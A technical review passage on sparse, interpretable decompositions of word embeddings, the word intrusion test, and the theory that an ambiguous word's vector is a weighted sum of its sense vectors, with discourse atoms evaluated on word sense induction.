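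Several of the results fit this explanation. The gains were 3.2 and 1.4 points for the two sets of 300-dimensional vectors, but 5.3 and 6.7 points for two sets with 50 and 48 dimensions. Two cruder methods, which made the vectors sparse without making them longer, scored 69.0 and 69.8, below the dense vectors. Only one task did not use a classifier. It compared cosines with human ratings of similarity, and the codes did better for two sets of embeddings and worse for the other two. Faruqui and colleagues did not test 3,000 arbitrary nonlinear functions of each vector, which would be a good control.

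### Spotting the odd word out

Faruqui and colleagues measured readability with the word intrusion test. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced the test for topic models, which sort the vocabulary of a document collection into themes. A judge sees a topic's five most probable words and one intruder, in random order, and tries to pick the intruder. Most people immediately pick "apple" from "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", but they can only guess with "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire" because those words share no clear theme.

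The intruder must have a low probability in the topic under test, so that it does not fit by accident. It must also have a high probability in some other topic, because judges could reject a rare word for its rarity alone, without understanding the topic. Chang and colleagues found that topic models that predicted unseen documents better often had less interpretable topics.

The word-vector version of the intrusion test shows a person the four highest-ranking words of a dimension and one intruder, which the person must pick out. The intruder ranks in the bottom half of that dimension and in the top 10% of another. In one question, the words are "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", and "identity" is the intruder. Random guessing is correct 20% of the time.

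Faruqui and colleagues asked three judges 100 questions about the dense vectors and 100 about the sparse codes. The judges were right 57% of the time for the dense vectors and 71% for the codes, and each judge did better on the codes. Their agreement rose less, from a Fleiss' kappa of 0.40 to 0.45, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

For each of the four sets of embeddings, Faruqui and colleagues based the questions on the 25 dimensions whose values varied most across the vocabulary, not on typical dimensions. This may be why the dense vectors, which are supposed to be unreadable, did so well.

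### SPINE, an encoder instead of a search

Subramanian and colleagues replaced the search for coefficients with a small neural network. SPINE is a sparse autoencoder for word vectors, years before researchers trained such networks on the activations of language models. It computes the code z and the reconstruction x̃ as

z = f(Wx + b) and x̃ = Vz + c

The function f, a capped ReLU, changes negative numbers to 0 and numbers above 1 to 1, and leaves the rest unchanged. In *xSense*, Chang, Chi and colleagues (2018) point out that the columns of V play the same role as the atoms in sparse coding. SPINE has 1,000 of these columns for 300-dimensional vectors.

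Training minimises the average squared error plus two sparsity terms. The first penalises any hidden unit whose average activation over the vocabulary exceeds 0.15. A unit could avoid this penalty without being sparse by giving every word an activation of 0.15, so the second term adds z(1 − z) for each unit and word, where z is the unit's activation for that word. This second penalty is 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275 per word for a unit with an activation of 0.15 everywhere, and zero for a unit with an activation of 1 for 15% of the words and 0 for the rest.

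| | Faruqui and colleagues | SPINE |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to the data | Squared error | Squared error, with noise added to the input |
| Sparsity | ℓ1 penalty on every coefficient | Limit on each unit's average activation, plus z(1 − z) |
| Coefficients | Optimised separately for each word | One formula for all words, with values from 0 to 1 |

The ℓ1 penalty shrinks every coefficient but doesn't control how the zeros are spread across dimensions, so one dimension may be active for most words and another for none. SPINE's terms push activations towards 0 or 1 and stop any unit from being active too often. When Subramanian and colleagues tried an ℓ1 penalty in their autoencoder, they had to set it so high to make the dimensions as coherent as those from SPINE's terms that the reconstruction suffered.

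The encoder makes coding fast, since a new word needs only one matrix multiplication and the function f. But it can't always find the right coefficients, even when the dictionary is perfect. In the toy dictionary, cars, Italian and clothing lie on the three coordinate axes, and sport points along (2/3, 1/3, 2/3). For the cars unit to return the right coefficient for any word that combines cars with one other atom, its weights must give 1 for cars and 0 for Italian, clothing and sport. The first three requirements force the weights to be (1, 0, 0), but these give 2/3 for sport instead of 0. So whatever its weights, the cars unit will be wrong for some words. A search avoids this error because it chooses the coefficients together, so once sport has accounted for part of a vector, less is left for cars.

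Subramanian and colleagues tested SPINE on GloVe and word2vec vectors with 300 questions for each method. Three crowd workers answered every question, and the majority answer counted. This is how the results compare with the earlier ones:

| Test | Dense vectors | Codes of Faruqui and colleagues | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faruqui and colleagues, highest-variance dimensions | 57% | 71% | not tested |
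| Subramanian and colleagues, GloVe | 23% | 28% | 68% |
| Subramanian and colleagues, word2vec | 26% | 42% | 75% |

SPINE has a large lead, and its top words also look better. One of the main GloVe dimensions for "internet" begins "nhl, writer, writers, drama, soccer", while SPINE's dimensions for the same word include "youtube, myspace, twitter, advertising, ads" and "wireless, telephone, cellular, cable, broadband".

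Still, part of the gap may come from the set-up. Subramanian and colleagues chose SPINE's settings using an automatic measure of topic coherence that correlates with human judgements, which is close to tuning for the test itself. For the rival method, they used settings that Faruqui and colleagues had tuned for word similarity, but with 1,000 atoms instead of 3,000, to match SPINE. They also drew the dimensions at random, which probably explains much of the drop from 71% to 28% and 42%.

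SPINE beat the dense vectors in 9 of 14 task comparisons but lost to the codes of Faruqui and colleagues in 8 of 14, and it had the lowest word similarity score for both sets of vectors. With 2,000 or more hidden units, its dimensions became more coherent but its task scores fell sharply. In the extreme case, a code that gave each word its own dimension would be trivial to read but would contain nothing about how words relate to each other.

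### Four words out of thousands

The intrusion test uses only the words with the highest values in each dimension. SPINE's target average activation of 0.15 allows a unit to be fully active for 2,250 of the 15,000 training words, but the judge sees only four of them, so the other 2,246 could be unrelated without affecting the score.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted the intruder test to sparse autoencoders trained on a small language model. Each question had four short texts that activated a given feature and one that did not. The four came from the same tenth of the feature's activation range, anywhere from the weakest to the strongest. Paulo and Belrose answered the questions themselves and found the intruder in 65% of them overall and in 78% of those with the strongest activations. Accuracy was lower for weak activations but still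 well above the 20% expected from guessing. Testing only the top examples therefore overstates how readable a feature is, though its weaker activations are not just noise.

In another version, all five texts activated the feature, but four were among its strongest examples and one activated it much more weakly. A language model acting as judge picked out the weak one 51% of the time. If a feature meant the same thing at every strength, the judge could only guess, and would be right about 20% of the time. So for many features, a label based on the top examples would describe the weaker ones badly.

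The top examples also depend on which texts or words one searches. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes a neuron in the language model BERT whose top sentences in one dataset seemed to be about song titles, while its top sentences from Wikipedia had nothing to do with them. Many neurons had a clear pattern within each dataset, but the pattern differed between datasets. Someone judging a dimension of a word code could be misled in the same way if they saw only common words, or only words from the news.

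The test also doesn't detect repetition between dimensions. Two of SPINE's three main dimensions for "mathematics" are about universities, with top words "sciences, honorary, faculty, chemistry, bachelor" and "university, professor, graduate, degree, bachelor". Each would probably pass the test, but the second adds little to the first.

*Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (Şenel, Utlu and colleagues, 2017) avoids the expense of having people check every dimension by hand. It uses 110 categories, such as jobs and cars, with more than 6,500 words in total. For each dimension and category, it measures how far the mean and spread of the category's values differ from those of the remaining vocabulary. In one GloVe dimension, for example, job words average 0.38 and the remaining words average 0.37, so the dimension barely separates them. In another dimension, the averages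 are 0.44 and −0.05, a clear difference.

This method uses all the words in a category, not just those at the top of a dimension, but it can only find categories that someone has listed. Şenel and colleagues note that people could group the sun, lemons and honey by colour, or snails, tractors and tortoises by speed, and that such groupings are almost unlimited. Language models may be a better way to reduce the cost of judging features. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, its scores correlated at about 0.85 with Paulo and Belrose's human scores.

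### Atoms that are words

Even a coherent dimension has no name until a person reads its top words and thinks of one. Templeton (2020), in *Word Equations*, avoided this step by using words as atoms. The dictionary consists of the fastText vectors of 3,000 common nouns, verbs and adjectives, so every atom has a name from the start. With the dictionary fixed, the computer only has to find the coefficients, again with an ℓ1 penalty. The code of a word then reads like an equation:

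carbon = 0.79 nitrogen + 0.30 fossil + 0.13 wood + 0.11 global + 0.10 atoms + …

Templeton picked the 3,000 words from about 11,000 candidates with a procedure that favours words close to many others but not too close to those already chosen. In early experiments, every atom also encoded grammar, so "swimming" might need an atom just because that atom was another participle. Templeton therefore added 11 atoms for grammatical properties such as "noun", "plural" and "past tense". Most of these are averages over words with the property or over pairs such as a singular and its plural. The method subtracts these grammatical directions from the word atoms and measures them separately. With the usual setting, a word has about 20 nonzero coefficients, including the grammatical ones.

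Some of the equations make sense. "Churchill", for example, is mostly "wartime", with some "quotation" and "statesman". Others include terms that a person would be unlikely to choose, such as a small amount of "oats" in "Coulson" and a weight of −0.25 on "papal" in "autistic".

On the intrusion test, judges scored 31% with the fastText vectors, 77% with the codes of Faruqui and colleagues and 80% with the word equations. The last two scores are too close to tell apart. When judges also saw the atom's name as a hint, they scored 84%, significantly more than without it. This shows that the names are informative, but the 84% can't be fairly compared with the scores for the other codes, which came without hints.

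The 77% is far above the 28% and 42% that the same method scored in the tests of Subramanian and colleagues. Templeton used different embeddings and 3,000 atoms instead of 1,000. The questions may also have been easier, because the intruder did not have to rank high on another dimension. Scores from different papers are therefore not comparable, and only the order of the methods within one test means much.

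Templeton's task results also help explain why sparse codes do well with classifiers. A classifier of film reviews was right 85.4% of the time with fastText vectors and 87.5% with a less sparse version of the codes, which had 127 nonzero coefficients per word. Accuracy fell to 85.1% when Templeton multiplied the codes by their atoms and added up the results to approximate the original 300-dimensional vectors. For a task that sorts questions by the type of answer they expect, the three figures were 84.2%, 86.2% and 81.4%. The codes did better than the fastText vectors only before they were converted back to 300 dimensions, as one would expect if the advantage came from the added dimensions.

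The short codes lose much of the information. With 20 coefficients per word, the reconstructed vectors sorted only 75.8% of the questions correctly. On analogies like the one with "king" and "queen", accuracy was 88% with the fastText vectors, 33% with the reconstructed vectors and 20% with the codes themselves. Templeton adds that sparse coding can give two similar vectors very different codes, so the equations for similar words may share few terms.

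An atom's name can also be misleading. In the film review classifier, one of the atoms that counted in favour of a positive review was named "shall", which has no obvious connection to praise. The words with the largest coefficients for that atom were "henceforth", "herein", "hereafter", "thereof" and "hereby". From these, Templeton concluded that the atom stood for a formal, old-fashioned tone, which is rare in angry internet comments.

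## Is the vector of an ambiguous word a sum of vectors for its senses?

Sparse coding can express the vector of "tie" as a sum of atoms, but it can do the same for almost any vector. Whether these atoms are related to the senses of "tie" depends on how training combines several senses into one vector.

Arora and colleagues proposed an answer in a 2016 preprint, which they revised heavily before publishing it in 2018. Imagine that someone goes through the training text and relabels every "tie" as tie₁ when it means clothing, tie₂ when it means a drawn match, and so on. The computer then learns a vector for each label and leaves the vectors of all other words as they were. The claim is that the ordinary vector of "tie" is close to a weighted sum of these sense vectors:

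v(tie) ≈ a₁ · v(tie₁) + a₂ · v(tie₂) + …

The published argument for this consists of a model of how text arises and two theorems about it.

### From average contexts to word vectors

In the model, text comes in short windows of n words. Each window has a topic vector c, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. Given c, the model draws each word of the window independently, with probability

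p(w | c) = exp(c·v_w) / Z_c

Here Z_c, the partition function, is the sum of exp(c·v) over the whole vocabulary. The argument assumes that Z_c depends only on the length of c, with Z_c ≈ Z · exp(‖c‖²) for some constant Z.

Now try to guess the topic from a single word w. By Bayes' rule, the density of c given w is proportional to

exp(c·v_w − ‖c‖² − ½cᵀΣ⁻¹c)

This is a Gaussian density with mean (Σ⁻¹ + 2I)⁻¹v_w. If all n words of the window are known, the same calculation gives the mean (Σ⁻¹ + 2nI)⁻¹(v₁ + … + vₙ). Averaging this better-informed guess over all windows that contain w must give back the guess from w alone. Setting the two equal and solving for v_w gives Theorem 1:

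v_w ≈ A u_w, with A = n(Σ⁻¹ + 2I)(Σ⁻¹ + 2nI)⁻¹

The vector u_w is the average of the word vectors in the windows around w. The matrix A is the same for every word, so a word's vector is a fixed linear map of its average context.

In a direction where the topic has variance σ², A multiplies the average context by n(1 + 2σ²)/(1 + 2nσ²). With ten words per window, this factor is 1.04 for a variance of 10 and 8.5 for a variance of 0.01. So A strengthens the directions in which topics vary little, relative to those in which they vary a lot. This is useful because plain averaging exaggerates the few directions that all word vectors share, at the expense of the more informative ones, as Khodak, Saunshi and colleagues (2018) point out in *A La Carte Embedding*.

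Theorem 2 needs only a little arithmetic on top of this. If 600 of 1,000 windows around "tie" are about clothing and 400 are about matches, the average context of "tie" is 0.6 times the average clothing context plus 0.4 times the average match context. Multiplying everything by A gives

v(tie) ≈ 0.6 · v(tie₁) + 0.4 · v(tie₂)

Each sense's vector is weighted by the fraction of the word's occurrences that have that sense. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) notes that the sense vectors don't have to be at right angles for this weighted sum to work.

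Strictly, though, the model can't be true of both a word and its senses. If each sense's probability is proportional to an exponential of c·v, the word's probability is proportional to a sum of two exponentials. No single vector v makes exp(c·v) proportional to that sum for every c, unless the two sense vectors are equal. Theorem 2 is therefore an approximation, and the proof doesn't establish how accurate it is for real words.

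### The partition function

The result depends mainly on the assumption about Z_c. Without it, dividing by Z_c could give the density of c almost any shape. The mean of c would then no longer be a linear function of v_w, so there would be no single matrix A.

The assumption extends a result that Arora, Li and colleagues (2015) proved for *RAND-WALK*, an earlier model by the same researchers in which the topic vector has length one and drifts slowly through the text. If the word vectors are spread evenly over all directions, Z_c is nearly constant for most topics, because a sum over tens of thousands of words is about the same whichever way c points.

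Real word vectors don't spread out so evenly. Mimno and Thompson (2017) found in *The strange geometry of skip-gram* that skip-gram vectors occupy a narrow cone, though vectors from related methods need not. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) divided the smallest value of Z_c over a set of test directions by the largest, which would give 1 if Z_c were constant. The ratio was 0.7 for word2vec but only 0.065 for GloVe. After they removed the mean vector and the two or three directions with the most variance, the ratios rose to 0.95 and 0.6.

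This damages Theorem 2 less than it seems to, because the proof only needs the logarithm of Z_c to be a quadratic function of c, and Z_c need not be constant. If all word vectors share a mean μ, the logarithm gains a term c·μ, and the theorem relates v_w − μ to u_w − μ. Weights that add up to one stay the same. A few directions with large variance change only the quadratic part of the logarithm.

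But the logarithm of Z_c is exactly quadratic only if the word vectors follow a Gaussian distribution, and ICA can find its directions only because the distribution is not Gaussian. The theorem and ICA make opposite assumptions about the same vectors. Both can still be useful, since the quadratic part of the logarithm dominates when topic vectors are short.

### How fast a rare sense disappears

Suppose "tie" has two senses with shares 0.6 and 0.4, and their vectors have length one and are at right angles. If the word vector is the sum of the sense vectors weighted by these shares, it is (0.6, 0.4), which has length 0.72. Its cosine is 0.6/0.72 = 0.83 with the more common sense and 0.4/0.72 = 0.55 with the other, so both senses are easy to detect.

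If a word's two senses have shares of 0.98 and 0.02, the cosine between the word's vector and the rare sense's vector is only about 0.02. Two random directions in 300 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√300 = 0.058, positive or negative. The rare sense's cosine is therefore smaller than the typical chance cosine between unrelated vectors. The rare sense would need a share of about 0.055 to reach 0.058.

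Even that is optimistic if the sense's direction isn't known in advance. Among 60,000 random directions, the one closest to the word's vector will have a cosine of about 0.24 with it by chance, and a sense must account for about 20% of the word's uses to equal that. If Theorem 2 holds, most rare senses should be hard to tell from chance matches.

Assuming equal lengths also overstates the cosines of rare senses. Zhou and Bollegala (2022), in *On the Curious Case of ℓ2 norm of Sense Embeddings*, trained separate vectors for the senses in SemCor, a corpus with hand-labelled senses. The squared length of a sense's vector had a correlation of 0.44 with the logarithm of the sense's frequency. A word's longest sense vector belonged to its most frequent sense 90% of the time for GloVe and 96% for skip-gram, compared with 68% for a sense chosen at random. In the example above, a rare sense with a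 vector of length 0.7 would have a cosine of 0.014 instead of 0.02.

If a word's senses are related, its vector has a higher cosine with the rare sense's vector, but the rare sense is no easier to find. For example, if the two sense vectors have a cosine of 0.3, the word vector's cosine with the rare sense is about 0.32, and nearly all of that comes from the common sense's vector.

### The logarithms of the first version

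The first version of the paper gave a more hopeful answer for rare senses. Arora and colleagues picked 100 random pairs of words, with frequency ratios from about 1 to 100. For each pair, they treated every occurrence of either word as one new word and computed its vector, keeping all other vectors fixed. The new vector lay close to the plane spanned by the two old ones, with an average cosine of 0.97.

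The weights were not the words' shares, however. The more frequent word had a weight of about 1 whatever the ratio. The weight of the rarer word fell with the logarithm of the frequency ratio r, roughly as 1 − 0.5 · log₁₀ r in a revision from July 2016. The fit was loose, with a correlation of 0.67. This is how the two sets of weights compare for perpendicular vectors of length one:

| Share of the rarer sense | Its cosine with the word vector, weights equal to shares | Its cosine with the word vector, logarithmic weights |
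|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 20% | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.15 |

With logarithmic weights, the cosine for a sense with a 2% share is still well above the 0.058 typical of chance, though the sense would be hard to pick out from thousands of candidates.

The logarithm comes from the embedding method. The derivation in the first version uses vectors whose dot products approximate pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how many times more often than chance two words occur together. Take a neighbour that occurs only near the rarer word. Merging leaves the number of joint occurrences unchanged, but if the rarer word has a 2% share, the merged word is 50 times as frequent as the rarer one was. The ratio to chance therefore falls by a factor of 50, and its logarithm falls by log 50 ≈ 3.9. Merging subtracts a constant from the dot product instead of multiplying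 it by 0.02. After several simplifications, such as that no neighbour occurs near both words, this leads to

v ≈ (1 − c₁ log(1 + 1/r)) · v₁ + (1 − c₂ log(1 + r)) · v₂

where c₁ and c₂ are small constants that depend on the words.

Suppose a word's rare sense has a 0.02 share of its occurrences and its common sense has 0.98. If a neighbour occurs 400 times as often as chance near the rare sense and as often as chance near the common one, it occurs 0.02 · 400 + 0.98 · 1 ≈ 9 times as often as chance near the word as a whole. A vector that reproduces the counts needs a dot product of log 9 ≈ 2.2 with this neighbour. Weighting the sense vectors by their shares gives only 0.02 · log 400 ≈ 0.12, which corresponds to 1.13 times chance. Training an embedding to fit logarithms of counts therefore strongly favours giving rare senses more weight than their share.

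The published version replaced this analysis with the two theorems, although its text still mentions logarithmic weights. Both accounts treat the word vector as a sum, but they differ in how much of a rare sense remains in it.

### Three tests

Arora and colleagues tested Theorem 1 by fitting the matrix A on some words and using it to predict the vectors of held-out words from their average contexts. The predicted vectors had an average cosine of 0.94 to 0.96 with the real ones, compared with 0.58 for the average contexts without A.

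Khodak and colleagues used the same idea to predict a word's vector from a definition of the word. They tested this on 300 words removed from a set of word2vec vectors. Among more than 250,000 candidates, the true vector had a median rank of 165.5, compared with 3,381 when they just added the vectors of the words in the definition. They also used the method to make vectors for individual word senses.

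This is good evidence that a word's vector is nearly a linear function of its contexts, but it provides little evidence about rare senses. At a cosine of 0.95, the part of a vector that the prediction misses is 31% as long as the vector itself. In the perpendicular example, a sense with a 20% share contributes less than that, so the predictions could be this accurate even if training treated rare senses quite differently from common ones.

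A more direct test of Theorem 2 merged random pairs of words into pseudowords throughout the text, then retrained the embeddings. For GloVe, the cosine between a pseudoword's vector and the sum of its two words' vectors, weighted by their shares of its occurrences, averaged 0.91 with 10 pairs and 0.77 with 30,000. Merging 30,000 pairs replaces 60,000 words, so most pseudowords also have merged neighbours. This makes the test harder but perhaps more realistic, since the neighbours of real ambiguous words are often ambiguous themselves.

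The cosines can't be used to distinguish share weights from logarithmic weights. For perpendicular vectors of length one, the two sums differ by at most about 22 degrees, a cosine of 0.93. A high cosine can also come almost entirely from the more frequent word. If that word is nine times as common as its partner, its vector alone has a cosine of 0.99 with the predicted sum. Reporting the fitted weights, as the first version did, would have been more informative.

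Pseudowords also differ from natural ambiguous words, whose senses are often related. Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026), in *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, measured this difference with word2vec on cooking recipes and children's stories. The average distance between a word's 20 nearest neighbours was 0.28 and 0.32 for natural words with unrelated meanings, but 0.36 and 0.40 for pseudowords such as "structalade", made from "structure" and "marmalade". They deliberately chose the most dissimilar pairs, so randomly chosen pairs may give less extreme results.

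The remaining test used real words and their senses in WordNet, a database of English word meanings. Arora and colleagues measured the angle between a word's vector and the span of its sense vectors, which is the set of all their weighted sums. The average cosines were between 0.72 and 0.76. Four random directions in 300 dimensions would give about 0.12, so the senses account for much of the word vector. But 42% to 48% of its squared length lies outside the span, which could be due to missing senses, inaccurate sense vectors or a failure of linearity. The test also allows any weights, even negative ones, so it can't show that the weights equal the shares. And since related words tend to have similar vectors, a fair baseline would use the senses of a closely related word instead of random directions.

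### Senses labelled by Wikipedia's links

A later study, *Probing for Semantic Classes* (Yaghoobzadeh, Kann and colleagues, 2019), comes closest to the original thought experiment. It used the links in Wikipedia articles as sense labels. A link from "apple" to the page about the company marks that occurrence as an organisation, and a link to the fruit's page marks it as food. With 34 such classes and 550 million words of text, the study trained an ordinary vector for each word and a separate vector for each of its classes.

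They then built two artificial vectors for every word. One was the sum of the word's class vectors weighted by their shares, as in Theorem 2, and the other weighted all classes equally. A small neural network predicted each word's classes from a vector alone. Its F1 score combines the proportion of predicted classes that were correct with the proportion of true classes it found. For 300-dimensional skip-gram vectors, the scores were 0.75 for the sum weighted by shares, 0.79 for the ordinary vectors and 0.83 for the equal-weight sum.

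Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues conclude that ordinary word vectors weight senses somewhere between the two extremes. This is consistent with logarithmic weights, which would give rare senses more weight than their share of occurrences, but less than common senses. Still, in a related set of embeddings, the network became much worse at finding a class once it accounted for less than 30% of a word's occurrences. For the sum weighted by shares, the drop came at 40%.

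The evidence about the weights is indirect, because two vectors can be equally easy to classify without being similar. In another task, the network had to distinguish words with one class from words with several. It was right 81.2% of the time with ordinary vectors and 81.1% with the sum weighted by shares, so the ordinary vectors no longer had an advantage. With the equal-weight sum, it was right 97.1% of the time.

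*One Representation per Word* (2017) offers some support for the idea that the vector is a sum. It compares ordinary embeddings with SENSEMBED, which has a separate vector for each sense. SENSEMBED did not do better at recognising senses in context, even with sense labels at test time, which suggests that combining a word's single vector with those of its neighbours may be enough. A sum would explain this, because adding the vector for "river" to the one for "bank" would strengthen the part about rivers and leave the part about money unchanged. But a vector could contain the same information in some other form, so the result doesn't show that the parts add up linearly.

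Given these results, a sum of sense vectors is a good first approximation to the vector of an ambiguous word. The weights depend on frequency but probably favour rare senses more than Theorem 2 allows. For many uses, this difference hardly matters. When Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues tested the vectors on five standard language tasks, the sum weighted by shares did at least as well as the ordinary vectors on every task with a reported comparison. The equal-weight sum usually did worst. For example, it labelled "Friday" as a place in a sentence about an announcement by the US Attorney's Office, because there is also a Friday Mountain.

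## Can sparse coding pull the senses of a word apart?

Even if a word vector is exactly a weighted sum of its sense vectors, the sum alone doesn't reveal them. Suppose that "tie" means clothing in 60% of its uses and a drawn match in the other 40%, and that we know these weights:

v(tie) = 0.6 · v₁ + 0.4 · v₂

This gives 300 equations, one for each coordinate, with 600 unknowns. Any vector can serve as v₁. For example, if v₁ is the vector of "volcano", then v₂ = (v(tie) − 0.6 · v(volcano))/0.4 satisfies every equation exactly.

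Sharing one dictionary across the whole vocabulary makes such splits unlikely. The remainder v₂ would need an atom that hardly any other word could use, but with 60,000 words, five atoms per word and 2,000 atoms in total, an average of 150 words use each atom.

Arora and colleagues use "discourse" to mean a topic. They call the shared atoms discourse atoms because they expect the vector of a clothing topic, for example, to represent the clothing sense of many words. Earlier methods of finding senses usually clustered the contexts of each word separately, so nothing connected the clothing sense of "tie" with "shoe". Discourse atoms connect them automatically because both words can share the same atom.

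### Learning the atoms with k-SVD

Arora and colleagues found the atoms with K-SVD, an algorithm that Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006) developed for signals such as images. It starts from an initial dictionary and alternates between two steps.

1. **Sparse coding.** Keep the atoms fixed and find a code for each word. A common method, orthogonal matching pursuit, picks the atom with the largest dot product (ignoring the sign) with the word vector. It then picks the atom with the largest dot product with whatever is left, and so on up to the limit, refitting all the coefficients after each pick.
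2. **Dictionary update.** Take one atom at a time and look only at the words that use it. From each of their vectors, subtract the contributions of the word's other atoms. The remainders r should point roughly along the atom. Replace the atom with the unit vector d, and the words' coefficients with the numbers a, that minimise the sum of ‖r − a·d‖² over these words. A standard matrix factorisation, the singular value decomposition (SVD), gives the exact solution.

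If each vector could use only one atom, with a coefficient of 1, sparse coding would be k-means clustering. It is thus a kind of clustering in which a word can belong to several clusters.

The first step can fail even with a perfect dictionary. In the toy dictionary of cars, Italian, clothing and sport, the vector for "tie" was (0.4, 0.2, 1.2), or 0.8 clothing plus 0.6 sport. Its dot product is 1.2 with clothing and 1.13 with sport, so matching pursuit picks clothing first. This leaves (0.4, 0.2, 0), which has a dot product of 0.4 with cars and 0.33 with sport. Matching pursuit therefore picks cars second, and a two-atom code misses the sport sense.

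Arora and colleagues ran k-SVD on 300-dimensional vectors that they had trained on 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, allowing each word at most five atoms. They also tried limits that varied between words, for instance with word frequency, but these worked no better. A higher limit mostly adds noise. The atoms in a word's code tend to be quite different from each other, so the squared coefficients of a unit-length vector add up to about 1 at most, and the more atoms a word uses, the smaller some of the coefficients must be. In 300 dimensions, the best match among 2,000 random directions also has a cosine of about 0.2 with any given vector, so some atom will always seem to fit what remains of the word's vector after the earlier atoms are subtracted.

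Arora and colleagues settled on about 2,000 atoms by running k-SVD several times from different random starts. A large fraction of the atoms from one run had a very close match in another, and merging the two dictionaries without duplicates gave one of about the same size. This is good evidence that many of the atoms don't depend on the random start, though they did not report the fraction or how close a match had to be.

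About 100 of the atoms appeared to be meaningless. Arora and colleagues filtered them out because they were either used to represent a large number of words or not close to any word. They suspect that such atoms absorb patterns the text model can't explain, such as those due to grammar and very common words.

Most coefficients were non-negative, although the procedure did not require it. Arora and colleagues suggest that the topics in which a word appears explain its use better than the topics in which it doesn't. This fits the idea that a word vector is a sum of senses with positive weights. But flipping an atom's sign also flips the signs of its coefficients, so one can always make at least half of them positive. Arora and colleagues did not report the proportion of non-negative coefficients, and the finding is informative only if it was well above half.

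### The atoms of "tie" and "spring"

The words closest to an atom show what it is about. These are the closest words for the five atoms of "tie" and the five atoms of "spring":

| Atom | "tie" | "spring" |
|---|---|---|
| First | trousers, blouse, waistcoat | beginning, until, months |
| Second | season, teams, winning | dampers, brakes, suspension |
| Third | scoreline, goalless, equaliser | flower, flowers, flowering |
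| Fourth | wires, cables, wiring | creek, brook, river |
| Fifth | operatic, soprano, mezzo | humid, winters, summers |

Several real senses are easy to recognise, including neckties, drawn matches, car parts and small streams. Arora and colleagues note that the last one or two atoms are often wrong, as the opera singers are here. Such errors are likely when a procedure keeps adding atoms until it reaches the limit of five.

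The atoms are also closer to topics than to senses. "Tie" has two atoms for sport but none for tying a knot. "Spring" has three atoms related to the season, one each for the calendar, flowers and the climate, but none for jumping. An atom can even reflect grammar. The words closest to another atom are "slapping", "pulling", "plucking" and "squeezing", which share an ending as well as a theme.

Zhu, Noraset and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Sense Definition Modeling Using Word Sense Decompositions*, found the same problem in word2vec vectors trained on news. They obtained 4,058 atoms, and their code for "cabinet" was

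cabinet = 1.6 · parliament + 0.93 · closet + 0.81 · ministry + 0.47 · stoneware + 0.47 · appointee

with each atom named here after its closest word. These five atoms cover two senses, the piece of furniture and the group of ministers. Someone who counted the atoms to find out how many senses a word has would get five for "cabinet", and would get five for most words with a single sense too.

A larger dictionary does not separate finer senses. In *Extending and Improving Wordnet via Unsupervised Word Embeddings* (2017), Khodak, Risteski and colleagues report that the atoms become repetitive once there are more than a few thousand. To get finer senses, they searched for a small group of words close to each other, to the ambiguous word and to one of its atoms. This could separate the television channel Fox News from the film company 20th Century Fox.

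### Grouping uses by sense

Word sense induction is the task of grouping the uses of a word by sense without a dictionary. *SemEval-2010 Task 14* (Manandhar, Klapaftis and colleagues, 2010) describes a competition in this task with 50 nouns and 50 verbs. The test set had 8,915 passages, mostly from the news, in which people had labelled the sense of the target word. The words had 3.8 senses on average.

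To enter discourse atoms in such a test, one has to decide which atom applies in a given passage. For an atom a, a word w and a passage c, Arora and colleagues used

p(a | c, w) ∝ p(a | w) · p(a | c) / p(a)

The first factor is how often the word uses the atom, estimated from the atom's coefficient. The second is how well the atom fits the passage, estimated from its dot product with a weighted average of the passage's word vectors. Dividing by p(a) corrects for atoms that fit almost any text. Averaging the atoms with these probabilities as weights gives a vector for this use of the word, and k-means then groups the vectors for different uses. A wrong atom may do little harm here. For example, the opera atom of "tie" would get a low probability in most passages about neckties or football.

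The competition scored methods by V-measure and paired F-score. The V-measure is the harmonic mean of homogeneity, which is high if each group contains one sense, and completeness, which is high if each sense stays in one group. The paired F-score is based on pairs of uses. Its precision is the proportion of same-group pairs that share a sense, and its recall is the proportion of same-sense pairs that the method puts in the same group.

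The F-score rewards putting all uses of a word in one group, and the V-measure rewards putting each use in its own group, though neither grouping is useful. For example, if six of ten uses of "tie" are about clothing and four are about matches, a single group gets an F-score of 64% and a V-measure of 0. Ten separate groups get an F-score of 0 and a V-measure of 45%.

Arora and colleagues compared their results with those of three other embedding-based methods, from Huang and colleagues (2012), Neelakantan and colleagues (2014) and *Geometry of Polysemy* (2017). The table also includes two baselines and two entrants from the original competition.

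| Method | V-measure | F-score |
|---|---|---|
| One group per word | 0 | 63.5 |
| Four random groups | 4.4 | 31.9 |
| KCDC-GD, 2010 entrant | 6.9 | 59.2 |
| UoY, 2010 entrant | 15.7 | 49.8 |
| Huang and colleagues | 10.6 | 38.1 |
| Neelakantan and colleagues | 9.0 | 47.3 |
| *Geometry of Polysemy*, two groups | 7.3 | 57.1 |
| *Geometry of Polysemy*, five groups | 14.5 | 44.1 |
| Discourse atoms, two groups | 6.1 | 58.6 |
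| Discourse atoms, five groups | 11.5 | 46.4 |

With five groups, discourse atoms score 11.5 on V-measure and 46.38 on F-score. They beat Huang and colleagues' method on both measures. Compared with the method in *Geometry of Polysemy*, they do better on one measure and worse on the other. The method is therefore competitive with other embedding methods of its time, as Arora and colleagues say.

KCDC-GD had already scored higher on both measures than discourse atoms with two groups, and UoY had scored higher on both than discourse atoms with five. These systems had the advantage of learning from the competition's training set of 879,807 passages, whereas discourse atoms come from ordinary word vectors. No method in the table has a higher F-score than putting every use of a word in one group.

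Contextual language models later did much better. HyperAI's *Word Sense Induction On Semeval 2010 Wsi 1*, a table of published results, lists a BERT-based method with a V-measure of 40.4 and an F-score of 71.3.

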